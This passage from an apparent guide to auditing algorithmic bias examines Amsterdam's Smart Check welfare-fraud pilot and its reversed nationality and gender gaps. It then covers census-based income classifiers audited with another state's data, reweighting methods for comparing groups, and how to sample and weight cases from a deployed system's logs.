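In the original data, non-Dutch applicants were 1.29 times as likely as Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged. At 7% prevalence, the ratio rises to 1.70 and the gap from 4 percentage points to nearly 17. The original data made the model look fairer on the city's measure because a larger share of the non-Dutch applicants were labelled "investigation-worthy", which left fewer who could be wrongly flagged. If some of those labels reflected caseworkers' prejudice, that prejudice helped make the measured gap smaller.

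The false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong, was higher for Dutch applicants in the original data but is higher for non-Dutch applicants at 7% prevalence. It reverses because the calculation makes prevalence equal in the two groups, not because 7% is low. At 50% prevalence in both groups, the rate would still be higher for non-Dutch applicants, at 43% compared with 37% for Dutch applicants. If prevalence fell in both groups but the odds of needing an investigation stayed 1.67 times as high for non-Dutch applicants, as in the original data, the rate would remain higher for Dutch applicants.

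The 7% is only an illustration. It is the share of people caseworkers flagged, and investigators cleared more than half of those they looked into. The Participation Council, which represented welfare recipients and advised the city, put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%. At that prevalence, the ratio of false positive shares would still be 1.70, and the false discovery rates would be 95% and 96%. The model's error rates would probably change too, because the training cases had all looked suspicious to somebody, and an ordinary application with nothing wrong should be easier to clear.

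The figures also have sampling error. They correspond to about 61 wrongly flagged people among 345 non-Dutch applicants and 120 among 876 Dutch ones. With those counts, the 4-point gap in false positive share has a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 9 points, so chance could explain it. The gap in false positive rates is 18 points, with an interval from 9 to 27. This bias was therefore harder to detect with false positive share, the measure the city had chosen.

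Lighthouse Reports does not specify which of the three datasets these rates describe. Across both groups, 51% of the cases were positive, which matches the share in the past investigations used for training. But the ratio of 1.29 also matches the 30% difference reported for the pre-pilot.

### What went wrong in the pilot

The city had hoped to investigate fewer people, but in the pilot the model flagged more people than caseworkers usually did. Lighthouse Reports blames the threshold, since the model was trained on data in which more than half of the cases were positive.

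As a rough estimate, if half of the training cases were positive and the scores were accurate probabilities for cases like those, a score of 0.56 would mean a 56% chance that an application needed investigating, or odds of 1.27 to 1. Lowering prevalence from 50% to 7% multiplies those odds by 0.075, giving about 0.1, or a probability of 9%. To flag only applications with at least a 56% chance of a problem, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. This calculation assumes that the training cases and real applications differed only in prevalence, which probably wasn't true.

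Lighthouse Reports considers the threshold easy to fix and the reversed bias harder, but the two may be connected. The police face searches showed that moving a threshold can change the gap between groups as well as the number of errors, so a higher threshold might have produced a different gap in the pilot.

### Possible reasons for the reversal

Reweighting brought the nationality gap against non-Dutch applicants close to zero before the pilot. A gap against Dutch applicants then appeared when the reweighted model went into use. Lighthouse Reports compares the original model in the pre-pilot with the reweighted model in the pilot, which combines the two changes. Reweighting can explain why the first gap nearly disappeared, but it can't by itself explain the later gap against Dutch applicants. It explains even less of the change for women and men, because men were still more likely to be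 wrongly flagged after reweighting.

The correction may have looked more successful than it was. If the city adjusted the weights until the gap disappeared on the pre-pilot applications, those applications no longer provided an independent test. There could then have been a gap in either direction among new applicants.

The applicants may also have changed. The pre-pilot applications date from the second year of the pandemic, and the pilot took place between April and August 2023, though sources differ on the exact dates. If Dutch applicants in 2023 more often had several addresses on file or a history of benefits, for example, the same model could have flagged more of them. City officials could have checked for this by comparing the 15 features in the two periods.

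A fall in prevalence alone would probably have pushed the nationality gap the other way. Suppose reweighting had made the false positive shares exactly equal in data with the prevalences calculated above, 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. The false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants would still be about 1.3 times the rate for Dutch applicants. If prevalence then became equal in the two groups, non-Dutch applicants would be about 1.3 times as likely to be wrongly flagged, but in the pilot Dutch applicants were wrongly flagged more often.

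The reviewers may also have changed their standards. An investigator could call an application suspicious in the pre-pilot without affecting anybody, but in the pilot that judgement could delay a family's income. Because the label was subjective, a small change in judgement could reverse the measured bias even if the model behaved the same way. Suppose the model flags 40 of every 100 women and 40 of every 100 men, and reviewers consider half of the flags justified. The false positive share is then 20% for both groups. If reviewers clear two more of the women and two fewer of the men, the shares become 22% and 18%, and women are 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged.

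The results for caseworkers give this explanation some support. Their investigations also had real consequences, and the people they wrongly flagged were more often women and Dutch nationals. Both results would make sense if investigators cleared these groups more readily when a decision mattered. But caseworkers might instead have sent investigators weaker cases against women and Dutch nationals, which would not explain the pilot's results. The published information about the pilot doesn't show whether its results came from a change in reviewers or a change in applicants.

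Chance could also explain the reversal, because 1,600 applications is a small sample. If half of the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a 22% higher share for women would be 18.3%, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from 0.98 to 1.52. The difference would be statistically significant only if the model wrongly flagged at least about 18% of the men. The 14% difference in the other direction before the pilot is even easier to attribute to chance, unless the pre-pilot was much larger than the pilot. Lighthouse Reports found reversals for most of the groups it examined, which makes chance less likely, but the groups overlap. Anyone with Dutch citizenship also counts as having a Western nationality, so a reversal for one group makes a reversal for the other more likely.

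A combination of these causes is the most plausible explanation. To separate them, the city could have run both versions of the model on both the pre-pilot and the pilot applications. It could also have given the same reviewers a mix of old and new files, with the date, the applicant's group and the model's label removed. The totals the city gave Lighthouse Reports already cover both versions on all three datasets. They can't fully separate the causes, because investigators would not have examined many of the pilot applications that only the original model would have flagged.

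### The comparison with caseworkers

Few public bodies test their staff for bias before replacing them with software, so Amsterdam's results for caseworkers are unusual. They also show why percentages like those in the table are not enough to compare caseworkers with a model. If caseworkers flag 7% of applicants and half of those flags are wrong, they wrongly flag 3.5% of applicants. A 30% relative difference between groups is then about one person in every 100. For the original model, the same relative difference was four people in every 100, because it flagged many more applicants.

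The journalists' two accounts disagree about whether the city could directly compare the model's screening with the caseworkers' during the pilot. Pulitzer Center says a human reviewed each application at the same time as the model scored it. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The official description of Smart Check in Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* may explain the difference. Enforcement staff checked whether the applications flagged by the model really needed investigating. The staff who normally handle applications received the rest and could still refer any of them for investigation.

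If the pilot followed that procedure, someone looked at every application, but only after the model had sorted it. For a fair comparison, caseworkers would have to screen the same applications without knowing the model's answer. Otherwise, the city could compare the pilot only with caseworkers' results from another period, when the applicants may have been different. The same problem affects the claim that the model was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The 20% improvement in accuracy that the city measured before the pilot may not have come from comparable cases either.

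The city's project summary on openresearch.amsterdam reports that the model appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports, however, found that the pilot mostly increased the number of investigations and barely changed the chance that an investigation was justified.

Both could be right if they counted false positives differently. Suppose caseworkers flag 70 of 1,000 applicants and are wrong about 40, while the model flags 100 and is wrong about 55. The false discovery rate falls slightly, from 57% to 55%, but 15 more people face a needless investigation. The city had chosen the false positive share as its measure of fairness, so it should have treated this increase in needless investigations as a worse result.

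### The decision to stop

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate. But he and others on the team didn't think this was a reason to abandon the model, and they wanted about 12 more months to test and improve it. De Zwart recommended ending the project in early November 2023. He argued that the city had not shown the model to be useful or necessary enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment.

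Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. It could continue only if the city could rule out unintended discrimination with certainty, and the city couldn't. He later told the council that he would have found it hard to defend a pilot in which the algorithm showed "enormous bias". The council accepted his decision the following April. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

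The pilot's results justified keeping the model out of routine use, but they were weaker evidence that it was worse than the process it would have replaced. No statistical test can prove that a system doesn't discriminate, and the city did not require such proof of its caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that stopping also meant choosing to return to a process with its own biases. More time might have helped, but only if the team had used it to find out whether the applicants, the reviewers or the model had caused the reversal. Another year of the same pilot would mainly have reduced the uncertainty due to chance.

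Amsterdam promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but postponed it several times. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a letter prepared for the council in 2024, Groot Wassink wrote that the city could not prevent bias entirely, because everybody has some. He announced a pilot that would add random checks to the ones staff start when something looks suspicious. If investigators judge both kinds of case by the same standard, the random checks would let the city estimate how often each group's applications contain problems and compare that with how often caseworkers suspect problems in them.

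## Census-data classifiers audited with another state's data

Nobody could tell how far each Amsterdam test was from the true gap, because the true gap was unknown at every stage. With US census records, researchers can calculate it. They train a classifier, treat one state as its deployment population, and measure the gap there. They can then see what an auditor would have concluded from another state's records.

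The records come from the American Community Survey, which about 3.5 million households receive each year and must answer by law. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) turned the survey into prediction tasks, such as predicting whether a working person earns more than $50,000 a year, or whether someone under 65 with an income below $30,000 has public health insurance. No company uses the classifiers trained on these tasks, but they resemble ones that lenders and insurers might use.

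The tasks replace UCI Adult, a 1994 dataset that more than 300 fairness papers had used. Its task was to predict whether a person earned over $50,000, which only 12% of Black people and 11% of women did in 1994. A program that always answered "no" would therefore have been right for nearly nine in ten people in these two groups. A standard classifier was right for 91.4% of the Black people and 92.7% of the women in the data, compared with 85% of everyone. An auditor who compared only these accuracies might have wrongly concluded that the classifier worked best for Black people and women.

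### A California model tested on other states

*P2NIA* (Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues, 2025) considers a company that has trained an income classifier on Californians. An outside auditor can submit cases and see the classifier's predictions but does not know the makeup of the company's own population, so the auditor submits survey records from another state. The audit measures demographic parity, here the difference between the shares of men and women predicted to earn over $50,000.

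The true gap in California was 1 percentage point. With another state's data, the auditor's estimate was off by about 13 points on average. Wrong labels can't explain the error, because this measure uses only the model's predictions, and the model was the same throughout. The error must come entirely from differences between states in how jobs, working hours, education and the other inputs are distributed among men and women.

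Garcia Bourrée and colleagues fail a model if its gap exceeds 20 points. Under this limit, an auditor using data from Nebraska, South Dakota, Wyoming, North Dakota, Idaho or Utah would have failed a model with almost no gap in California. The researchers derive the limit from the four-fifths rule, which applies to a ratio rather than a difference. A model that predicts a high income for 45% of men and 31% of women has a gap of 14 points, so it passes their test, but it fails the four-fifths rule because the ratio is 0.69. An auditor applying the four-fifths rule would probably have reached the wrong verdict with data from many more states.

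A true gap of 1 point is surprisingly small for an income model that nobody had corrected for sex, and Garcia Bourrée and colleagues don't explain it. If the true gap were larger, most of the errors would be smaller. But Ding and colleagues found similar instability for race. When they trained a model on one state's data and tested it on data from the others, the racial gap in predictions could grow or shrink. Equalising the groups' prediction rates in the first state did not guarantee equal rates elsewhere.

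Some states are unsuitable substitutes for a comparison by race. The percentages below, from *Context matters for fairness* (Ghodsi, Alani and Ntoutsi, 2022), describe working people in the 2019 survey.

| Place | White | Black | Other | Earn over $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 61.4 | 4.3 | 34.3 | 44 |
| Maryland | 64.6 | 22.4 | 13.0 | 51 |
| Mississippi | 66.4 | 29.9 | 3.7 | 28 |
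| Montana | 92.0 | 0.4 | 7.6 | 32 |
| Puerto Rico | 66.5 | 12.7 | 20.8 | 12 |

Montana's 0.4% is 20 people. The problem with Puerto Rico is different. When Ghodsi and colleagues tested a model trained there on data from elsewhere, it missed high earners at similar rates across racial groups, but only because it labelled high earners in the minority groups as low earners and must have done much the same to white high earners.

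### How wrong the auditor can be

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also prove a theorem about this error. Let D be the company's population, D′ the auditor's, and μ the absolute gap that a model m has in each. The total variation distance δ(D, D′) is the share of cases that one would have to replace to turn one population into the other. The theorem states that, for any α between 0 and 1, there are two populations and a model such that

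δ(D, D′) = α and |μ_D(m) − μ_D′(m)| = α.

The proof constructs an example in which each person belongs to group 0 or group 1, with equal probability, and has a random number between 0 and 1. Some people also carry a marker. The model selects unmarked people if their number is above one half. It selects marked people only if they belong to group 1.

Nobody in the company's population has the marker, so the model selects half of each group and the gap is zero. In the auditor's population, a share α of each group has it. The gap there is

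(1 − α) × (½ − ½) + α × (1 − 0) = α.

The populations differ only in that share of marked people, so the distance between them is also α. The same example also applies to gaps in true positive rates if every case is truly positive.

If 10% of the auditor's cases have the marker and none of the company's customers do, the auditor reports a gap of 10 points that the customers don't experience. The model contains an unfair rule, but the rule never applies to them. If instead 10% of the customers have the marker and none of the auditor's cases do, the auditor misses a real gap of 10 points.

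The theorem proves that an error of this size can happen, but not that it is typical or the worst possible. The error can be much larger than α for a small group. Suppose group B makes up 10% of the population, and the auditor's test data has the wrong people for half of B and the right people for everyone else. The two populations then differ in only 5% of cases, but B's selection rate, and therefore the gap, could be wrong by 50 percentage points.

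Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, work out how much the gap can grow if the auditor knows roughly how different the populations are. Under prevalence shift, the gap in selection rates between two groups can grow by at most

B₁ × |TPR₁ − FPR₁| + B₂ × |TPR₂ − FPR₂|,

where B is the largest plausible change in a group's prevalence, and TPR and FPR are its true and false positive rates. With rates of 80% and 10% in both groups, and prevalence uncertain by 10 points in each, the gap could grow by up to 14 points. A more accurate classifier has a larger limit, because its decisions follow the labels more closely.

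Under covariate shift, each group instead contributes up to

√( β × (1 − β) × Var(ω) ),

where β is its selection rate in the auditor's data and ω is how many times more common each kind of input is in the company's population. If β is 50% and ω has a standard deviation of 0.1, that is 5 points per group. Chen and colleagues checked the limits on income predictions for men and women. Inputs such as race and working hours varied far more between states than the label did, so covariate shift was the better description. But the resulting limit on the gap in selection rates was informative only for some thresholds. An outside auditor may also have no basis for choosing B or the variance of ω.

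Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose that the company supply the data. The auditor specifies the groups to compare and the number of cases needed. The company runs its model on its own records, then disguises them before giving them to the auditor. It can disguise them by changing entries at random or by generating artificial records that preserve the relations between group, label and prediction.

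Random changes to the data shrink the measured gap, but the auditor can correct for them if the company discloses how often it makes them. Suppose the company independently keeps each person's sex and prediction with probability 73% each, and otherwise switches them. With equal numbers of men and women, a 10-point gap would appear as about 2 points, and the auditor would scale it back up. This correction also magnifies sampling error, so stronger privacy requires more cases for the same precision.

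In the experiments, these disguised records gave much better estimates than profiles invented by drawing each attribute independently. Inventing more profiles did not help, because the estimate converged to the wrong value. Independent draws give men and women the same mix of jobs and hours, so they measure the gap adjusted for those differences, in a population that does not exist. However, the main experiments used a weak privacy setting, and results for the artificial census records were unstable at some stronger settings.

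The proposal relies on the company to use the right model and leave nothing out, much as Lighthouse Reports had to rely on Amsterdam's officials. The company's stored records also may not represent the people it serves now.

### Unequal results from the best possible predictor

An audit can find a performance gap between groups that no better model would remove, even when the test data represent the population correctly. Pfohl and colleagues study the best possible predictor, which gives each person a score equal to the true probability of a positive label given the inputs. Even this predictor generally performs unequally across groups on such data.

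Suppose 10% of clerks and 60% of electricians earn over $50,000, regardless of group, and a classifier uses only a person's job. It makes the fewest errors by predicting "no" for clerks and "yes" for electricians, so it misclassifies 10% of clerks and 40% of electricians. Group A has 800 clerks and 200 electricians, and group B has 200 clerks and 800 electricians. The classifier therefore misclassifies 16% of A and 34% of B, and its false positive rate is 10% in A and 64% in B. Yet no classifier could make fewer errors using job alone, or using job and group together.

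Pfohl and colleagues use causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects, to show how groups can differ. They connect group membership to the inputs or the label with a two-headed arrow, which represents unrecorded factors that vary between groups, such as living conditions. They don't treat group membership itself as a cause.

In three of the diagrams, the inputs X affect the label Y, as education affects income:

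- Under covariate shift, the groups differ only in their mix of inputs, as in the example of the clerks and electricians.
- Under outcome shift, both groups have the same education, but something unrecorded, such as pay discrimination, gives one group lower incomes for the same education.
- A complex causal shift combines the two.

In the other three, the label affects the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms:

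- Under prevalence shift, the disease is more common in one group but looks the same in both.
- Under presentation shift, it is equally common in both but looks different, for example because breast tissue obscures the lungs on some X-rays.
- A complex anticausal shift combines these two.

For each diagram, Pfohl and colleagues ask whether the gap disappears when both groups have the same distribution of inputs, labels or scores. The answer depends partly on whether the model uses group membership.

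| How the groups differ | What to match if the model does not use group membership | What to match if the predictor uses it and is optimal for each group |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Inputs X | Inputs X or scores R |
| Prevalence shift | Labels Y | Scores R |
| Outcome, presentation or complex shift | Neither X nor Y is enough | Scores R |

Matching inputs works under covariate shift because two people with the same inputs get the same score and have the same chance of a positive label. It fails under prevalence shift because two patients with the same cough get the same score, but the one from the group with more flu is more likely to have flu. Matching labels works under prevalence shift because patients with flu have the same symptoms in both groups, so their scores have the same spread. If the model also takes the group as an input, it will score the same cough higher in the group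 with more flu, and matching labels will no longer remove the gap.

Matching scores works in the last column because, when a predictor is optimal for each group, a score of 30% means a 30% chance of the outcome in every group. Any remaining difference in average performance comes from one group having more people with uncertain outcomes. Under covariate shift, matching scores also works for the best predictor that does not use group membership.

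The applicable diagram depends on which variables the data include. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) gives the example of an employment model trained in West Virginia and used in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. Because education affects employment, if it is missing from the inputs, people with the same recorded characteristics have different chances of employment in the two states. Matching people on those characteristics is then not enough to make the two states comparable.

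### Comparing a group with a reweighted population

To carry out the matching, Pfohl and colleagues compare each group with the whole population, reweighted to resemble that group. For a group a and a matched characteristic V, their statistic is

T_a = performance in group a − performance in the whole population, weighting each person by Pr(A = a | V),

where A is group membership. The weight is the probability that somebody with that value of V belongs to group a. This is related to the resampling of chest X-rays, but it leaves the group itself as it is and changes the population around it.

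In the example, 20% of clerks and 80% of electricians belong to group B. Weighting the 1,000 clerks by 0.2 and the 1,000 electricians by 0.8 gives weighted counts of 200 and 800, the same mix of jobs as in B. The weighted error rate is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 40% = 34%, the same as B's, so T_B is zero and the difference in jobs explains the whole gap.

Now suppose that only 50% of B's electricians earn over $50,000. The classifier still predicts "yes" for them, so it is wrong about half, and B's error rate rises to 42%. Since most electricians belong to B, the classifier is wrong about 48% of all electricians. The weighted population therefore has an error rate of 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 48% = 40.4%, and T_B is 42 − 40.4 = 1.6 points. The next table compares this result with those from other ways of measuring the same gap.

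| Comparison | Error in B | Error in the comparison group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and A as they are | 42% | 16% | 26 points |
| Both with B's mix of jobs | 42% | 34% | 8 points |
| Both with A's mix of jobs | 18% | 16% | 2 points |
| Both with equal numbers in each job | 30% | 25% | 5 points |
| B and the reweighted population (T_B) | 42% | 40.4% | 1.6 points |

T_B is small because B is compared with a population that includes it. The classifier's error rate is 10 points higher for B's electricians than for A's, but 80% of the electricians in the comparison population are B's. T_a is therefore better for testing whether a gap remains than for measuring its size, and its values for large and small groups are not directly comparable.

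T_B shows only that job does not fully explain the gap. A T_a above zero does not prove that the model is bad. B's electricians are equally likely to have high or low incomes, so no rule based on job and group could make fewer errors than the model does.

Pfohl and colleagues chose this weighting because the weights can't exceed 1. The more obvious method weights the group to resemble the population, which requires dividing by Pr(A = a | V). If only 1% of people in an occupation belong to the group, each of them would count 100 times, and a few unusual people could determine the result. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* avoids this by concentrating on characteristics that both groups share, which here gives the row with equal numbers in each job.

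### Income and public insurance in California

Pfohl and colleagues first checked the predictions in the diagrams on simulated data, where they largely held. They then applied the method to two of Ding and colleagues' tasks, using several years of survey records from California. The next table gives the size of each group and the percentage with a positive label.

| Group | People, income task | Earn over $50,000 | People, insurance task | Have public insurance |
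|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 412,572 | 50.4 | 236,842 | 29.9 |
| Hispanic | 313,007 | 20.0 | 317,534 | 39.3 |
| Asian | 151,163 | 44.9 | 104,642 | 28.6 |
| Black | 40,764 | 32.7 | 41,090 | 50.7 |
| Multiracial | 23,781 | 37.4 | 20,734 | 32.3 |
| Other | 8,910 | 30.4 | 8,590 | 39.7 |

For income, matching the inputs explained much of the performance gap between each group and the population. Adding race or ethnicity to the model's inputs improved its predictions only slightly. Both results suggest that the income task is fairly close to covariate shift, where groups differ mainly in age, education, occupation, hours and the other recorded inputs.

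For public insurance, by contrast, matching the inputs generally left a gap, and adding race or ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group. People with the same recorded characteristics must therefore have different chances of having public insurance depending on their group. One possible reason is that Medicaid eligibility depends on household income and family size, while the model's inputs included a person's own income but neither of these.

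In the income task, the same score also meant something different for the small "Other" group, mainly American Indian, Alaska Native and Pacific Islander people, than for everyone else. Adding race or ethnicity as an input did not solve this, but training a separate model for each group did. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the shared model may have fitted this group badly because it made up less than 1% of the data. If so, more data or a better model might help, though neither would remove a gap due only to a different mix of jobs.

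The researchers left out the weights that the Census Bureau supplies to make the sample represent the state, so their results describe the people in the survey file rather than the state's population. Weighting the sample to match a deployment population is a separate step from applying the Bureau's weights.

### When a bad model passes the test

If a model does not use group membership, matching inputs under covariate shift makes the gap disappear no matter how bad the model is. Suppose the income classifier answered "yes" for every clerk and "no" for every electrician. It would be wrong about 90% of clerks and 60% of electricians in both groups, so T_B would still be zero. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this limit. An auditor therefore also needs to know whether another model could do better on the same cases.

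Matching scores has a similar weakness. A lender could ignore applicants' finances and score everyone by their neighbourhood's average repayment rate. If both groups repaid at the same rate within each neighbourhood, equal scores would mean equal risk, and the lender would pass the test while still refusing reliable applicants from poorer areas.

T_a also becomes uninformative when the inputs almost reveal the group. If nearly everyone with a certain set of inputs belongs to B, the reweighted population consists almost entirely of B, and T_B is close to zero whatever the model predicts. An auditor should take this as a sign that there is hardly anyone outside B to compare with, although Pfohl and colleagues treat it as a case in which the inputs explain the gap. Chest X-rays are a likely example, since neural networks can infer a patient's race from them.

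Selection can invalidate both the crude and the adjusted comparison. In one of Pfohl and colleagues' simulations, negative cases have an 80% chance of entering the data in both groups, but positive cases have a 50% chance in one group and a 25% chance in the other. If 40% of each group is truly positive, the share among the selected cases falls to 29% in the first group and 17% in the second. A predictor that learns these shares will underestimate the risk in both groups, more so in the second.

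An audit on similarly selected cases won't reveal the problem, because the scores match the distorted labels. Comparing cases with the same score makes the predictor look equally reliable for both groups. An unadjusted comparison of accuracy or false discovery rates would also be wrong. This filter doesn't change a fixed classifier's true and false positive rates, but a filter that also depended on the inputs could distort them.

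Selection does less damage when it depends only on the inputs or the group, because the best predictor for each group remains correct in the full population, although average performance may change. When selection depends on the label together with the inputs or group, as in the problem raised by Amsterdam's training cases, the auditor needs outside information on how cases entered the data.

### Adjusting away discrimination

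Matching can also remove the discrimination an auditor is looking for. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) discusses Duke Power, an American company that began to require a high school diploma for promotion in 1955. The rule excluded many Black employees, and in 1971 the Supreme Court found that it had little to do with job performance. Comparing only Black and white employees with the same education would have made the gap in promotions look smaller, even though the diploma rule caused it.

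The same happens with redlining, the practice of refusing mortgages in minority neighbourhoods. Black and white applicants from the same neighbourhood may be refused equally often, so an audit that matches applicants by neighbourhood would then find no bias.

Jung and colleagues measured how much the choice of controls matters, using 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. The next table compares Black and Hispanic people's odds of being frisked with white people's.

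| Adjusted for | Odds relative to white people |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 1.7 times |
| Everything recorded before the frisk | About 1.2 times |
| Estimated risk of carrying a weapon | About 2 times |

The full set of controls included vague reasons for a stop, such as "furtive movements". Officers recorded these more often for some races than others, although they were poor predictors of whether somebody had a weapon. Controlling for these reasons treated them as good grounds for a frisk. Adjusting only for risk increased the gap, because the white people officers stopped were more likely to be armed (an estimated 2.7%, compared with 1.5% of Black people and 1.7% of Hispanic people).

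Jung and colleagues also simulated officers who ignored race but relied on the same recorded reasons. Adjusting for the full set of controls correctly showed that race itself had no effect on their decisions. But at equal risk, Black and Hispanic people still had 1.6 to 1.7 times the odds of being frisked. Adjusting for all the controls tests whether officers used race, while adjusting for risk tests whether the risk of a weapon justified the unequal frisk rates.

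Adjusting for risk has its own assumptions. The researchers could estimate risk only from people whom officers had frisked, and officers may have noticed things they didn't record. They calculated that an unrecorded factor would not eliminate the gap even if it tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon. The method also needs an outcome that doesn't depend on prejudice. Whether a frisk finds a weapon meets that requirement, but Amsterdam's label "investigation-worthy" was a judgement.

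An auditor of the income classifier faces the same choice when matching men and women on occupation and working hours. If a bank used the classifier to approve loans, matching would test whether the classifier treated men and women with similar work alike, but not whether the bank should rely on occupation at all. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) distinguishes "resolving" variables, through which a group difference is acceptable, from proxies, through which it is not. An auditor can't tell from the data which variables are which, because that depends on what the decision is for and what the law allows.

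More recent methods split a gap into parts by how each part arises. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) separates the part of a difference in loan refusals that arises through applicants' finances from the part that would remain if their finances were equal. *PopResume* (2026), which studies AI models that screen CVs, also isolates the part that arises through names and addresses. It describes cases in which opposing effects cancel out, leaving an overall gap close to zero.

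These divisions rely on causal assumptions that an auditor often can't check. A simpler precaution is to publish three figures: the crude gap, the gap after matching on characteristics shown to be connected to the outcome, and the gap after also matching on the disputed characteristics. At Duke Power, the last step would have added the diploma, and the fall in the gap would have suggested how much of it depended on the diploma rule.

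## Sampling and weighting to measure the deployed system

An auditor who can sample a system's own logs can estimate the deployment gap directly, without another state's records or a public collection of photographs, and can calculate how far chance might have shifted the estimate. With only an outside dataset, the auditor can sometimes get close to the same answer by weighting the cases, but this depends on assumptions that the auditor can't confirm from the dataset.

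### Auditing from the logs

Before drawing any cases, the auditor should write down exactly what the audit will measure. The table does this for the passport photo checker, and its last column gives an earlier example of each item making a difference.

| Item | Entry for the photo checker | Reason to settle it in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Automatic rejection, before any override by the applicant | Users of the British service could override a rejection |
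| Software version | The version in use | Amazon dismissed an audit as a test of outdated software |
| Threshold | The score at which the office rejects photographs | A police algorithm's false positive rate for Black women was 0% at one threshold and 71.6% at another |
| Period | January to March | The gap between men and women in Amsterdam reversed between two sets of applications |
| Population | The first photograph in each online application | Pooling employers hid disparities in single jobs |
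| Groups | Lighter and darker skin, separately for women and men | A single rate for Black people averaged very different rates for women and men |
| Metric | False positive rate | Amsterdam's chosen metric made one bias harder to detect |

Defining the population takes care. Some people upload several photographs because earlier ones keep failing, and a sample of all uploads would count these people more than once. The log also leaves out anyone who gave up before uploading a photograph, so the result doesn't apply to them.

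The operator then supplies a list of every case in the period, including those the system accepted, and the auditor picks cases with a random number generator. The auditor should draw the sample because an operator could leave out the cases the system handled worst, and nobody could tell from the remaining cases.

Next, people label the sampled cases without seeing the system's output. A labeller who knows that the software rejected a photograph may look harder for a fault. Mixing accepted and rejected photographs in random order prevents labellers from guessing the output.

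The auditor reports the gap with a 95% confidence interval, which for two independent random samples is approximately

gap ± 1.96 × √( p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B ),

where p is a group's false positive rate in the sample and n is its number of truly negative cases. If the checker wrongly rejects 110 of 1,000 acceptable photographs from group A and 80 of 1,000 from group B, the gap is −3 points, with an interval from −5.6 to −0.4. The formula treats every case as independent. If some people contribute several photographs, the interval has to allow for that, for example by resampling people instead of pictures.

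The same sample can also provide an adjusted gap. Pfohl and colleagues recommend reporting adjusted comparisons beside the unadjusted ones, and using knowledge of how the data arose to choose which characteristics to adjust for.

### How many cases to label

Suppose the auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gap, using the usual 5% significance level. The number of truly negative cases needed from each group is about

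n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B) ] / d²,

where d is the gap, 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and 0.84 to the 80% chance. With false positive rates of 11% and 8%, this gives 7.84 × 0.1715 / 0.0009, or about 1,500 per group.

The auditor has to guess the two rates beforehand, and the required sample size depends on that guess. Detecting a 3-point gap would take only about 420 cases per group if the rates were 1% and 4%, but about 4,200 if they were 40% and 43%. Halving the gap to be detected roughly quadruples the number of cases needed.

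These are truly negative cases, which the auditor can't identify until somebody has labelled them. If 80% of photographs are acceptable, labellers have to examine about 1,875 from each group. If group B makes up only 5% of applicants, a simple random sample would need 37,500 photographs to include that many from B. Sampling each group separately needs 3,750 in total, but this is only possible if the log records the group, and many logs do not.

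### Sampling some cases more heavily

Drawing more people from a small group doesn't distort that group's error rate, because everybody in the group has the same chance of selection, but it does distort any figure for the whole population, such as overall accuracy. Sampling flagged cases more heavily also distorts the group's false positive rate, and the auditor must correct for that distortion.

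The correction is to count each case in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. A case with a 1 in 18 chance stands for 18 cases in the log. If πᵢ is the probability of sampling case i, and fᵢ is 1 when the system flagged it and 0 otherwise, a group's false positive rate is

Σ (fᵢ / πᵢ) / Σ (1 / πᵢ),

with both sums over the group's labelled cases that turned out to be truly negative. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, describe the underlying method, known as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which survey statisticians have used since the 1950s.

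Suppose the log has 10,000 photographs from one group, and the checker flagged 1,000 of them. The auditor has the budget to label 1,000 photographs and chooses 500 flagged and 500 unflagged ones.

| | In the log | Labelled | Chance of selection | Acceptable, among those labelled | Acceptable, estimated for the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 500 | 1 in 2 | 300 | 600 |
| Not flagged | 9,000 | 500 | 1 in 18 | 475 | 8,550 |

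The estimated false positive rate is 600 / 9,150, or 6.6%. Without the weights, it would have been 300 / 775, or 39%.

The weighted estimate is also more precise than one from a simple random sample of the same size. Its standard error as an estimate for the cases in this log is about 0.2 points, compared with 0.8 for 1,000 photographs drawn at random. The log already records the exact number of flags, so the main unknown is the share of flags that were wrong, and half of the labels go towards estimating that share.

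Neyman allocation, a standard rule for dividing the labels, gives each part of the population a number of labels proportional to its size times the standard deviation of the outcome within it (*TS-Neyman*, 2026). For this false positive rate, the rule would assign about 780 of the 1,000 labels to flagged photographs. But only about 11 of the remaining 220 would be unacceptable photographs that the checker had missed, too few for a useful estimate of the true positive rate. An auditor who needs both rates should divide the labels more evenly.

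The standard deviations are also unknown at the start, so *TS-Neyman* proposes an algorithm that updates its estimates of them as labels arrive. This helps only if the auditor can request labels in stages.
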